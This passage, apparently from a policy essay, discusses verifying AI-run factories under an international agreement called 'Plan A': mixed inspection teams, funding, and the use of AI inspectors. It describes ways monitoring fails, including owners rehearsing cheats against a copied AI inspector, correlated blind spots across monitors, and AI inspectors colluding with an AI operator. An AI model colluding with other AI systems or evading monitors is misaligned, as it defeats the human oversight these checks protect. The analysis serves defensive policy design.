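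Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Friedman would also start small, with narrow obligations and limited inspections that either side could reverse. A pilot with a few volunteer factories in each country would fit both views. In a comment quoted by thezvi, Plan A co-author Ryan Greenblatt says a partial or poorer version of the plan would still be useful. A pilot could also provide data, which nobody has now, on how often an AI-run factory that follows the rules fails its checks.

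### Who would inspect

Under Plan A, all parties would monitor the zones. National inspectors, like the Americans at Votkinsk, have a strong motive to find a rival's violations, but the owner will suspect them of spying. An international agency would look more neutral, though UNSCOM lost much of that advantage by relying on governments for staff and intelligence. A customer's employees know the process best but want the product, and evaluators from a non-profit may need the owner's goodwill to be invited back.

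Uppsala University's data cover 99 verification mechanisms, but there is still no precedent at an AI-run factory to show which kind of inspectorate would cope best.

A mixed team seems most sensible for the drone plant. National inspectors from both sides could stand at the gate, where they would see only crates, and jointly hold the scrap. International agency staff could enter the production halls and report whether the counts agreed, without revealing how the robots worked. The rival governments would have to trust the agency on this, but they could check its figures against their own counts at the gate.

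Any public inspectorate would have trouble recruiting. Counting motors takes little training, but only a specialist can judge whether a neural network does what its owner claims. AI companies pay such specialists far more than public agencies usually do. If an agency can't match their salaries, it may have to rely on inexperienced staff or on experts on loan from the companies they are supposed to inspect.

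Under Plan A, money would be less scarce. A levy of 0.1% on each robot's $200,000 permit would raise $16 billion from 80 million robots, enough to pay 32,000 experts $500,000 each. But the agency's income would then grow with the number of robots, which might make it reluctant to recommend a lower cap. The governments could avoid this by fixing the agency's budget years in advance. The agency would also need a rule about how soon inspectors may take jobs with owners they have inspected, since the prospect of a very high salary could influence them long before they left.

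### The case for and against AI inspectors

AI systems could do part of the monitoring. In Plan A, AIs from other companies and countries watch what each AI does in the data centres and report anything suspicious to people. Teams of people also try to break through the security, as do AIs that deliberately act as if they were misaligned. A zone could use the same arrangement for its factories.

The strongest reason to use AI inspectors is that a plant with thousands of robots would produce more video and more program changes than any team of people could review. An AI inspector could compare every movement of every robot with the reference run. It could also be made to forget what it saw, whereas a human inspector will remember a rival's best production line. The two sides could run the AI inspector in a sealed room like the one proposed for data centres, and erase what it had recorded once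 it had given its verdict.

But the owner might get a copy of the AI inspector, or train something similar. The owner could then test millions of ways to cheat on the copy and use one that it missed. Human inspectors are harder to rehearse against because nobody can copy them. An AI inspector also depends on cameras and sensors, so false readings would mislead it as they misled the staff at Natanz.

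Using several AI inspectors helps only if they make different mistakes. If each misses 20% of violations and their errors are independent, all five inspectors in a group would miss the same violation about 0.03% of the time. If they learned from similar data, they might share blind spots, and the figure could be close to 20%. 80,000 Hours therefore describes Plan A's monitors as independently trained, but developers who use the same research and much of the same text may find that hard.

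AI inspectors might also cooperate with the AI operator, as OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents cooperated with one another in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in does not show that an AI inspector would side with a factory's operator against its own instructions, but observers should not assume that two AI systems will oppose each other just because they were given opposing jobs. Observers could let the inspector receive data from the plant but not send any back, so that the two systems could not negotiate.

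People can also test how well the AI inspectors detect cheating. Both sides could agree to have a human team smuggle a marked drone out of the plant or remove 50 motors from the store on a few secret dates a year. If the AI inspectors report only six of ten such tests, the two governments know roughly how much cheating the inspectors miss. But an AI operator might think of ways to cheat that the human team had not tried, so people should keep the jobs that do not depend on outwitting it, such as holding the scrap, attaching the seals and choosing which crates to open.
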